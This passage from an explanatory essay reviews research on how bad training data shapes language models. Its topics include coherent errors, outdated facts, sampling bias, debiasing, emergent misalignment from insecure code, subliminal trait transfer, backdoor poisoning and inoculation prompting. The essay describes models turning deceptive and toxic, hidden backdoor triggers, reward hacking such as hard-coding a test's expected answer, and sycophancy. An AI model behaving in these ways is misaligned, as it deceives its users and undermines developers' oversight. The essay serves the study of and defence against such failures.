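Text may also contain material that exposes a consistent error. Krestnikov added verification steps to problems with coherent errors, and the smallest models then gave the correct solution the higher probability in 71% of pairs, up from 47%. The child in the HackerNoon essay discovers her error in a similar way. But Krestnikov has only pairwise results here, which may again overstate how well the models do, and the models were given the checks in their training text rather than coming up with them.

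### The more common version

When the true and false systems in the training text are both internally consistent, a model mostly favors the more frequent one. In the smallest of Krestnikov's models, the false solution got the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. These are pairwise figures, but each problem had only one possible wrong answer, so probability was not divided among several wrong answers.

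Random errors do less well even in large numbers. In another experiment, each problem came with one correct solution and four different random errors, so 20% of the solutions were correct. The 86-million-weight model gave the correct solution a share of 36.1%. The correct solution's advantage over its frequency was at least as large as with a single error per problem, though each of these figures is based on only two training runs.

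A popular misconception has two advantages on the web: many people repeat it, and their versions agree. Whether a language model learns the correction then depends on how else the pages that contain the correction differ from those that repeat the misconception.

### Formal style

Text often carries clues to its reliability, and a language model can pick them up. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model now several generations old, on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. For example, a person might be born in Nanjing in five newspaper-style texts and in Paris in five novel-style texts. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to short statements of each version.

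The model gave more probability to the newspaper version than to the novel version in 64% of the statements, and to correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 60%. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. Its preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test statements sounded like a novel, so it was not simply matching their style. The model favored the newspaper version for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers.

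Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour a style because its claims tend to agree with the rest of the training text. They tested this with invented newspapers that made claims about people. For some of these people, plain biographies supported one group of newspapers nine times as often as the other. The model then also favoured that group's claims about other people, for whom the two groups contradicted each other and there was no supporting text. It could also learn that issues numbered below 1,000 were more reliable than those numbered above. The preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when both had equal support, and reversed when nine tenths of the supporting text agreed with the novels.

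This improves on counting votes, because a model can use a source's record on some questions to settle others. It comes close to what the HackerNoon essay means by questioning the evidence. But the record reflects how often a source agrees with other text, not how often it is right. If a hundred websites copy a false story, a source that repeats it will look reliable, and the model will give its other claims more weight. The experiments also used models fine-tuned on text about invented people, so they show how such a preference can arise but not that it arose this way in pretraining.

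### The kind of source

Style is one of several signs of what kind of author wrote a text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group authors by shared features. If accurate authors resemble one another, a model can learn a general "truthful persona" and continue a text as such an author would, even on topics those authors didn't cover in its training data.

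They tested the idea with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if an operator truly meant addition, 3 and 2 would give 5, but a source that took it for subtraction would give 1. Every equation carried the name of its source. In one version of the training data, some sources were nearly always right about all four operators and another was nearly always wrong. New sources then appeared with only three of the operators, and the model had to predict their answers on the fourth.

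The model predicted correct answers from a new source that had been right so far, and false answers from one that had been wrong. In a second version of the data, each established source was right about some operators and wrong about others. The model then predicted a false answer for the fourth operator even from the most accurate new source, because the established source most like it was wrong about that operator. Both versions contained true answers for every operator, but only in the first did accuracy on one operator go along with accuracy on another.

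Joshi and colleagues also tested whether such a model still holds both answers. Simple classifiers could read the true answer from its internal activity in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%, whichever kind of source it was imitating. So the model had kept both the true and the false systems and learned when to use each.

If this is also true of large models, a small amount of trusted data could change which answers they give. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a 2023 chatbot, on true answers to part of TruthfulQA, the test of common human falsehoods. On the remaining questions, which covered unrelated facts, human judges rated 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers lowered the share to 7%. General question-and-answer data didn't help, so practice with the format alone can't explain the improvement. But "no" is often the right answer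 in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may have partly learned to say "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the truthful share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a much clearer effect there, lowering the share to 31%.

### Facts that used to be true

Outdated text can make all these clues fail at once. In 2005, a careful encyclopaedia and a good newspaper, both well written and usually right, would have agreed that Pluto was the ninth planet. That claim was true then but is now a coherent error, and only the date distinguishes it from the current fact. It may also appear far more often than its replacement because people had more years to write it down.

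*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with up to 8 billion weights on 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, a public database. The changes included new heads of government, company chiefs and sports coaches. When asked who holds the post, each model gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53% to 54% of cases. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%, so this result alone doesn't show a strong bias towards the earlier holder.

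A model sometimes gives the old name but can produce the new one if the question includes a date. This happened with Llama-3.1-8B in about 7% of all cases, which is 10% of the cases in which it could produce the newer name and roughly one in eight of those in which it favoured the old name. In every model, the problem was more common for heads of state.

In these selected cases, putting a date in front of the question brought out the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. Copying the model's internal state at a single layer from a dated question into an undated one did so 72% to 85% of the time. Both results suggest that the model had learned the newer fact but the older one overrode it. But Hossain and colleagues could not build a detector that recognised such cases much better than chance, so developers can't yet correct only the answers that need it.

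A model that wrongly names the previous prime minister as the current one can still use tenses that fit the right year. It assigns a higher probability to a past-tense verb after "In 1990 there" and to a future-tense verb after "In 2040 there". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used such probabilities to estimate the present year implied by a model's use of tense. Across 13 models, the estimate was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. It also shifted between pretraining stages as the data mix changed.

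A model's internal activity also reflects the order in which it saw its training material. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers trained a model on six sets of material one after another. Using the model's internal activity, a simple classifier distinguished items in the first set from items in the last with over 90% accuracy on synthetic data. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. This information would help with outdated facts only if the model gave more weight to later material, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

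### Dates in the training text

Adding dates to the text is an obvious remedy that researchers have tried for several years. In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues added time stamps when training models that fill in missing words, a method that *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes as simple yet effective. More recent work shows that the order of the text affects whether a model learns to use the dates.

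Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained models on records of the lives of 25,000 invented people from 2000 to 2024. Birthplaces stayed the same, but employers and their cities changed. Each person's records were in chronological order for some models and shuffled for others, with or without a year at the start of each record.

With dated records in chronological order, the model did well on the period it had just read about and forgot the earlier ones. With the same records shuffled, it could answer questions about any year. The difference comes from what the year adds to prediction:

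value of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year

Suppose someone worked for one company for 12 years and for another for the next 12. Shuffling the records puts contradictory ones close together in training, so a model that ignores the year can do no better than give each employer a probability of one half, for a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69. Using the year can bring the loss to zero. If the records are in chronological order, nearly all the recent ones name the same employer, so the loss is close to zero with or without the year, and the model gains almost nothing by learning what the year means.

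Dates make outdated text useful for training, because the model can use the date to predict which of two answers will appear. The last digit played the same role in Krestnikov's pattern of errors, where it helped the model learn falsehoods. With dated text, the model can learn when each answer was true.

Shuffling makes models slower to learn later changes. The chronologically trained models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. Zhao and Zhu therefore shuffled the older records and kept the recent ones in order. Of the arrangements they compared, only this one produced a model that accurately answered both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. That model also needed 16% to 44% fewer steps to learn updates than one trained on the same records fully shuffled.

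Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, then received a short round of further training on records arranged in this way. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. That compares the model before and after the extra training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the order. The better evidence is that after training on the same records in random order, the model needed 1.8 times as many steps for each later update. None of these experiments included a model that had never been trained on the outdated facts, so they show how to organise old text but not whether training on it helps.

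Developers can also train a model directly to match the answer to the period. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and treats the old fact as the right answer for its own time. On questions that named an earlier period, the score for giving the fact that was true at that time rose from 0.782 to 0.954. Ordinary training on the same pairs lowered overall performance, because most of the pairs differed only in style and the training made the model less likely to give facts it had just learned. *TiMoE* (2025) instead trains separate parts of a model on data from separate periods and switches off any part whose period is later than the date of the question.

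All of these methods depend on knowing when a statement was true, and the date on a web page doesn't always show that. If someone copies a 2005 list of planets onto a new page today, the outdated list will appear under today's date.

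## When does bias in the data pass into the model, and can it be removed?

An error copied from an old list of planets is on the page for a reader to find, but sampling bias, as with the Boston potholes, may leave no error in any record.

### One file, two explanations

Suppose two districts of a city, Hillside and Riverside, have 100 potholes each. Residents use a phone app to report 80 of the potholes in Hillside, but only 20 of those in Riverside. A model that learns from these reports will predict four times as many potholes in Hillside as in Riverside, although both districts have the same number.

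Collecting more reports makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Hillside's true share is 50%, but with 100 reports it appears to be 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. With 10,000 reports at the same rates, the estimate is still 80% and the standard error falls to 0.4 points.

The number of reports from each district depends on two unknowns:

reports = potholes × share of potholes that residents report

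Many pairs of values give the same result.

| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the file | 80 | 20 |
| Equal streets, unequal reporting | 100 potholes × 80% | 100 potholes × 20% |
| Unequal streets, equal reporting | 160 potholes × 50% | 40 potholes × 50% |

Both explanations predict the same file, so no learning method can tell from the file which is correct. Kearns and Li's proof about malicious errors relied on a similar pair of possibilities that the data could not distinguish, but here nobody is trying to mislead the learner.

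A small street survey can test the 4-to-1 ratio that 10,000 reports seemed to confirm. Suppose a crew drives down a random tenth of the streets in each district and finds 10 potholes in each. If Hillside really had four times as many potholes as Riverside, a sample of 20 would include 10 or fewer from Hillside only about once in 400 surveys. The crew can also check its potholes against the file. If residents had already reported 8 of the 10 in Hillside and 2 of the 10 in Riverside, the city can estimate the totals as 80/0.8 = 100 and 20/0.2 = 100. These estimates are rough, since one more match in Riverside would have lowered its total to 67, but the survey is still enough to rule out the 4-to-1 ratio.

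An assumption about how the data were collected can substitute for an outside check. If the city assumed that every smartphone owner reports potholes at the same rate, it could correct the file using figures on smartphone ownership, but it couldn't tell from the file whether the assumption was true. Identifying sampling bias generally requires either an outside check or an assumption of this kind.

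The real app, Street Bump, detected bumps through drivers' phones, so it didn't even depend on people's willingness to report them. The City of Boston hoped residents could help find potholes without any effort. According to Education Week (2013), the researcher Kate Crawford pointed out that the resulting gaps in the data affected areas with many elderly residents as well as poorer areas. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, describes a closer equivalent of the street survey, in which a company's scans record damage whether or not residents report it, but warns against treating such scans as simply objective.

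Biased data can also affect decisions much more serious than pothole repair. During the COVID-19 pandemic, California used smartphone location data to decide where to impose stay-at-home rules. Stanford University's HAI institute describes research on demographic groups that such data under-represents.

The HackerNoon essay suggests that an AI could test self-reported diagnoses against the correlations between diseases and symptoms. Correlations drawn from the same reports aren't an independent check, but the more representative data that the essay also recommends could provide one.

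### Learning from the exceptions

Many biased datasets contain a few cases that contradict the bias. A collection of bird photographs might show nearly all ducks on water but a handful on land. A model can then score well by using the background instead of the bird, which researchers call relying on a spurious correlation. The exceptions make it possible, in principle, to distinguish the bird from the background.

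Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Learning from Failure* that bias in the data harms a model only when the bias is easier to learn than the intended task. They coloured the MNIST digits so that each digit had its own usual colour in 99% of its images, then tested networks on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit was right only 50% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on images without the correlation. But a network trained on the same biased images to name the colour was right 99.97% of the time. The correlation is equally strong in both directions, but colour is easier to learn than shape.

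They also found that a network learns a harmful bias early and the exceptions late, much as networks fit randomly wrong labels late. Their method uses this by training two networks at once, a deliberately biased one and the one they want to use, which I will call the main network.

The biased network learns with an altered loss, which multiplies the push from each example by a power of P, the probability that the network already gives to the target:

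push = P^q × ordinary push

With q = 0.7, an example at P = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary push, while one at P = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on what it finds easy and neglects the exceptions. The main network learns with the ordinary loss, but each example has a weight:

weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

Suppose nearly all zeros are red. For a red zero, the biased network might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the main network 0.8. Their losses are then 0.01 and 0.22, so the weight is about 0.04. For a green zero, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.5, which give losses of 3.9 and 0.69 and a weight of 0.85. The green zero therefore counts about 20 times as much as the red one.

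When 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour, the method raised accuracy on the unbiased test from 35% to 63%. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the gain came from about 300 exceptions. It depended on deliberately biasing the helper network. With 99% of the images in the usual colour, the method reached 74%, but only 50% when the helper network used the ordinary loss, which was no better than without the method. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) later argued that even the biased network in such methods isn't biased enough.

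The method repairs part of the damage from the biased data, but the model still falls well short of the 96% achieved by training on unbiased data. This is therefore not the kind of gain that would support the HackerNoon essay's claim.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) simplified the idea. The researchers trained an ordinary model for a limited time, collected the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second model on a dataset that repeated those examples many times. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most backgrounds match the bird's habitat, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the collected errors. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 73% to 87%, while average accuracy fell from 97% to 93%.

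Both methods need some examples that go against the bias. If every waterbird in the data were on water, the biased model would make no informative mistakes, and there would be nothing to repeat. Nam and colleagues state this assumption. It fails for the missing Riverside potholes because nobody reported them, so reweighting can't recover them.

A model also gets mislabelled examples wrong, so a method that emphasises the model's errors may emphasise false labels too. Similarly, a filter that removes high-loss examples may delete correct but unusual ones. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tackles spurious correlations and false labels together, but it still uses group labels in its validation set, a separate sample for choosing between versions of a model.

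### The labels behind the label-free methods

Both older methods depend on such labels more than their descriptions suggest. Just Train Twice doesn't require labels for the background of each training picture, but someone has to decide how long to train the initial model. If training stops too early, the model's errors include many ordinary examples, and if it goes on too long, the model memorises the exceptions and leaves no errors to collect. Liu and colleagues chose the length by checking accuracy for each group on the validation set. They then repeated the comparison using only average accuracy to choose the settings.

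| Accuracy on the worst group | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Celebrity hair colour, Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Celebrity hair colour, Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 40.6% |

The table shows that much of the methods' success came from the outside check. It doesn't prove that the methods lowered accuracy, because the 73% for ordinary training on Waterbirds also came from settings chosen with group labels. The check could be small, since 119 labelled Waterbirds pictures were enough to reach 87%. With half as many, accuracy fell to 76%.

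Later tests support this. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested Just Train Twice without group labels on four datasets. The method clearly beat ordinary training on coloured digits, but not on chest X-rays, celebrity photographs or online comments. An earlier benchmark, *Change is Hard* (2023), also found that the choice of model and knowledge of the relevant attributes were critical.

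Group labels can also describe the wrong groups. Alloula and colleagues discuss a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex, even after the numbers of men and women in the training data were balanced. Other researchers then found that the model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which were more common in one sex. The difference in performance disappeared when they balanced the test images for these objects. In Alloula and colleagues' own experiments, correcting for the wrong groups sometimes gave worse results than no correction.

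Medical datasets may also be too small for the check. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several correction methods on limited data with very strong spurious correlations. The validation sets contained so few exceptions to the correlations that choosing a model became unreliable. The most consistent method added artificially altered images to the training data to break the correlation. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

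Researchers are still trying to remove bias without labels. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses how examples cluster and claims results comparable to methods that use labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 46% to 64% without labels or retraining, though methods that use both reach 87% to 93% on a larger network. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that one can recover a spurious factor from the changes in a model's weights, but only under certain assumptions, including that the correlation is not a natural one, so this method also relies on an assumption about the data instead of an outside check.

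### Insecure code and unrelated behaviour

In these image experiments, the bias affects the task the model was learning. Fine-tuning on flawed data can also change a language model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the results: the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

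Their most informative comparison kept the same insecure code but changed the request. When the user asked for vulnerable code for teaching purposes, most of the effect disappeared. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so its content can't explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a model learns what sort of assistant would give the answer. An assistant that secretly adds vulnerabilities to a user's program is harmful, while one that supplies them for a lesson is doing what the user asked. Joshi and colleagues' models similarly inferred from a source's earlier answers whether its next one would be true. The comparison also complicates the distinction between bad inputs and bad targets, because changing the input altered what the model learned from the same bad target. Inoculation prompting, a later training method, builds on this finding.

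Replications have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect again in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised a measure of deception by 23 percentage points and a general measure of misalignment by 13. But only two of 12 open models showed the effect consistently in both training runs, and those two were very large, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights.

Presenting insecure code as teaching material seems to reduce the spread of misalignment in some models without reliably preventing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson's study of open models, in which misalignment stayed well below 1%. Models trained on the teaching version showed less misalignment than those trained on the ordinary insecure code, but still significantly more than models with no fine-tuning. In the 2026 paper's own experiments,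 misalignment rates did not consistently differ between the two versions.

Training data may not have to be harmful to make a model misaligned. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. A language model graded 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another group's experiment with insecure code. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similar rates suggest that some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may be a side effect of narrow, odd fine-tuning rather than the spread of a specific flaw.

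Measurement adds to the uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the overall rate of misalignment depends on the grader, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can behave very differently. A model with a low overall rate may still have changed greatly in one behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. The original finding still holds for GPT-4o, but not every model can be expected to generalise from bad code to bad behaviour.

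### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat.

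The numbers contain a statistical trace of cats, though a person reading them would find nothing to remove. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used an automatic method to approximately recover the teacher's instruction from such numbers. This worked even for datasets that had barely changed the student, as happened with two Llama models. The information was therefore in the data in every case, but training on it brought out the trait only in some students. A developer might also be able to use such a method to search a dataset for hidden traits before training on it.

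*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect, but it was stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one of the three models. The effect also occurred with a task that didn't involve numbers. The researchers could not repeat the main experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for it.

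Researchers also dispute the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the models with the most reliable results. If the LoRA explanation is right, the danger depends on the training method as well as the data, and a developer might avoid it by fine-tuning differently.

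### Why a few poisoned documents are enough

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. The HackerNoon essay mentions a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist messages after Twitter users interacted with it. A model trained on a large part of the web might seem much harder to corrupt, because an attacker's documents would be a tiny share of the total.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the largest over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack worked at every size with nearly the same number of poisoned documents. If those documents were one in 10,000 for the smallest model, they would be about one in 200,000 for the largest. How densely they appeared in the training batches made little difference.

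This differs from the experiments with random labels, where clean data could outweigh enormous numbers of errors, because a poisoning attack can create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. If the clean documents never contain that trigger, they don't teach the model any other response to it, however many of them there are. The share of poison in the whole collection then matters much less than its share among documents with the trigger, which is 100%. Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors offers no protection either, because it concerns average accuracy, which a backdoor hardly affects.

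The experiments tested models with up to 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models have, and the finding still needs independent replication. Further training on clean data weakened the attacks somewhat. Checking whether a backdoor remains is harder, because an ordinary test set won't contain the trigger.

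## Can bad examples in training make a model better behaved?

Bad examples can make a model better behaved, but only if someone knows what is wrong with them and acts on it. In the clearest experiment, toxic text in pretraining made a model more toxic at first but made the toxicity easier to remove. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the bad examples, which makes the model less likely to behave badly when it isn't asked to.

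### How rare features get tangled

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this can backfire. A model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, so it is hard to suppress the toxicity later without damaging something else.

The argument depends on how a model represents text. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A property such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more toxic the text. But models represent more properties than they have dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

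Li and colleagues measured the overlap for each property i as

entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other properties j

Here vᵢ is the unit-length direction for property i. The result is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical language have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units along the medical direction, and the model may start to garble medical answers. With an overlap of 0.1, they would move only 1 unit along it.

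The researchers tested this in a tiny model that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. Each feature was a short repeating sequence, and the sequences came from three generators. When one generator supplied little of the training text, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. Toxicity is probably entangled in the same way when filtering makes it rare in the training data. But a model has a limited number of dimensions, so giving one feature a clearer direction can push others closer together.

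### Steering a model away from toxicity

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. For clean text, they used about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they treated as almost completely toxic. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step.

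They then tested how well a simple classifier could tell toxic from harmless text using the activations of a single attention head, one of the model's 384 small components that move information between words. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. But more of its heads reached especially high accuracy, and the next step depends on those heads.

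That step is inference-time intervention, also called activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its weights alone. Li and colleagues chose 30 heads and shifted their activations at each new token. In simplified form:

steered activation = original activation − strength × toxicity direction

They tried weak, medium and strong steering and rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts. To see how much the steering reduced general ability, they measured the models' loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

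| Pretraining data and steering | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
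| 10% toxic, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with toxic data was clearly worse. With weak steering, it was less toxic on the Toxigen prompts than the strongly steered clean model, and its loss was much lower. The advantage was much smaller on the other set of prompts, where medium steering of the toxic model and strong steering of the clean one gave almost the same toxicity and loss. One possible reason is that the steering works best on prompts similar to the Toxigen texts used to train the classifiers.

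The steering that gave the lowest toxicity scores also made the model much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose to 3.23, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens each time, compared with 14 before steering. Weak steering raised the loss by only 0.03, so it is better evidence that the model kept its general ability.

The effect also appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a more common technique than steering. DPO trains a model on paired answers, and *Style-Debiased DPO* adapts it for outdated facts. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, where lower is better, and the model with 10% toxic data scored 13.0. This may be the most useful result in the paper, because the method needs no intervention while the model is running and barely reduces general ability (the losses were 2.71 and 2.73 respectively).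 Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gave a much smaller improvement, from 28.0 to 25.8.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded for 80% of the requests against the clean model and 82% against the one trained with toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 15-request difference could be chance, and it appeared only at the steering strength that most damaged the model's general ability.

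The model trained on toxic data did better on toxicity than the clean model after both received the same correction. This gain depends entirely on the correction, which in turn depends on an outside check, since people had to label thousands of texts as toxic or harmless. The model with 10% toxic data also saw roughly two billion more tokens than the clean model, and these came from a forum, where the writing differs from that on most web pages. The experiment didn't include a third model trained with the same amount of harmless forum text, which would have shown whether the toxicity itself mattered.

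When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues warn that the best share for other models has to be found by experiment.

### Asking for the flaw

Developers can use inoculation prompting during fine-tuning when their examples teach a model something useful and something unwanted at the same time. They add an instruction to the examples telling the model to do the unwanted thing, then remove that instruction when the model goes into use. The method has little in common with what psychologists call "inoculation", which prepares people to resist misinformation.

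In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. They tested one model trained this way, the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with a neutral instruction to be helpful and concise. It answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, though its fine-tuning data contained no English answers. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in normally written Spanish 96% of the time.

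The first of these figures depended on the wording of the test. When the instruction mentioned only being helpful, the share of answers in capitalised English fell to 35%.

The method also works when only some of the examples are bad. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions that were half in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered about 60% of new questions in Spanish. When they added the instruction to only the Spanish solutions, the model reliably answered in French.

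They also applied it to the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated misaligned answers to general questions, but the models still wrote insecure code. A similar-sounding instruction that mentioned code but not errors did not protect against misalignment, so the wording has to describe the problem. Inoculation probably also explains the earlier finding that misalignment was mostly prevented when users asked for the vulnerable code for teaching purposes.

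Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking, where a model satisfies the check instead of doing the task. If a programming problem asks for a function that adds two numbers, and the visible test checks that 2 and 3 give 5, a cheating solution always returns 5. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on only such cheats, with an instruction asking for code that passes only the given test. With two of their four instructions, the model then solved more problems correctly than before the fine-tuning. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so even cheating answers could teach it the right format and syntax.

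Their experiment with restaurant reviews shows more clearly what the method achieves. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating and every other review had a low one. The test data reversed this pattern. Adding an instruction that described the false pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. The model came close to the accuracy of one trained on unbiased reviews but did not surpass it, so the method reduced the harm from the biased data without making that data beneficial.

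Developers of the largest models already use inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result from Anthropic, where inoculation cut the misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning.

### Why the instruction helps

As with wrong labels late in training, an example pushes the model less when its target is already more probable. The push is roughly proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives the target. Suppose a model would answer a mathematics question in Spanish with a probability of 0.01. Training on a Spanish answer then pushes with a strength of 0.99. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and the model has little left to learn about Spanish. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so the model still has to learn to use them,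 and does so as a general habit.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching a model an invented association. They first trained it to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on German answers. When an ordinary instruction preceded these answers, the model came to speak German even as Bob. When "You are Alice" preceded them, it still spoke Spanish as Bob. If they skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" did not stop the German from spreading, so the instruction worked only because the model already associated Alice with German. The effect was weaker in a similar test with capital letters, for reasons that remain unclear.

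Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a formula:

change in normal behaviour = k × (level of the trait in the training data − level that the instruction already produces)

Strictly speaking, the first level is the one that training rewards. The factor k is how much of the effect of training carries over once the instruction is gone, with 1 meaning all of it. The table gives an invented example in which k is 1, the training data shows a trait at a level of 90 out of 100, and the model normally shows it at 10.

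| Instruction during training | Trait before training, with the instruction | Change | Trait after training, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +80 | 90 |
| Weak | 40 | +50 | 60 |
| Strong | 85 | +5 | 15 |

In Wichers and colleagues' own test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most of 32 combinations of traits and instructions.

The formula also predicts that an instruction will block a good trait as a side effect if it happens to produce that trait too. The researchers trained a model on playful, brief answers with an instruction asking for brevity, and the model learned to be playful without becoming brief. When the answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction asking for playfulness blocked both traits. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the model had little left to learn about empathy.

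### Choosing the instruction

If the explanation is right, a developer can choose an instruction before training by trying several on the original model and keeping the one that produces the most bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues tested whether the instructions that produced more bad behaviour in the original model also worked better in training. The correlation was 0.90 for the false pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for reward hacking with the Mixtral model and for sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

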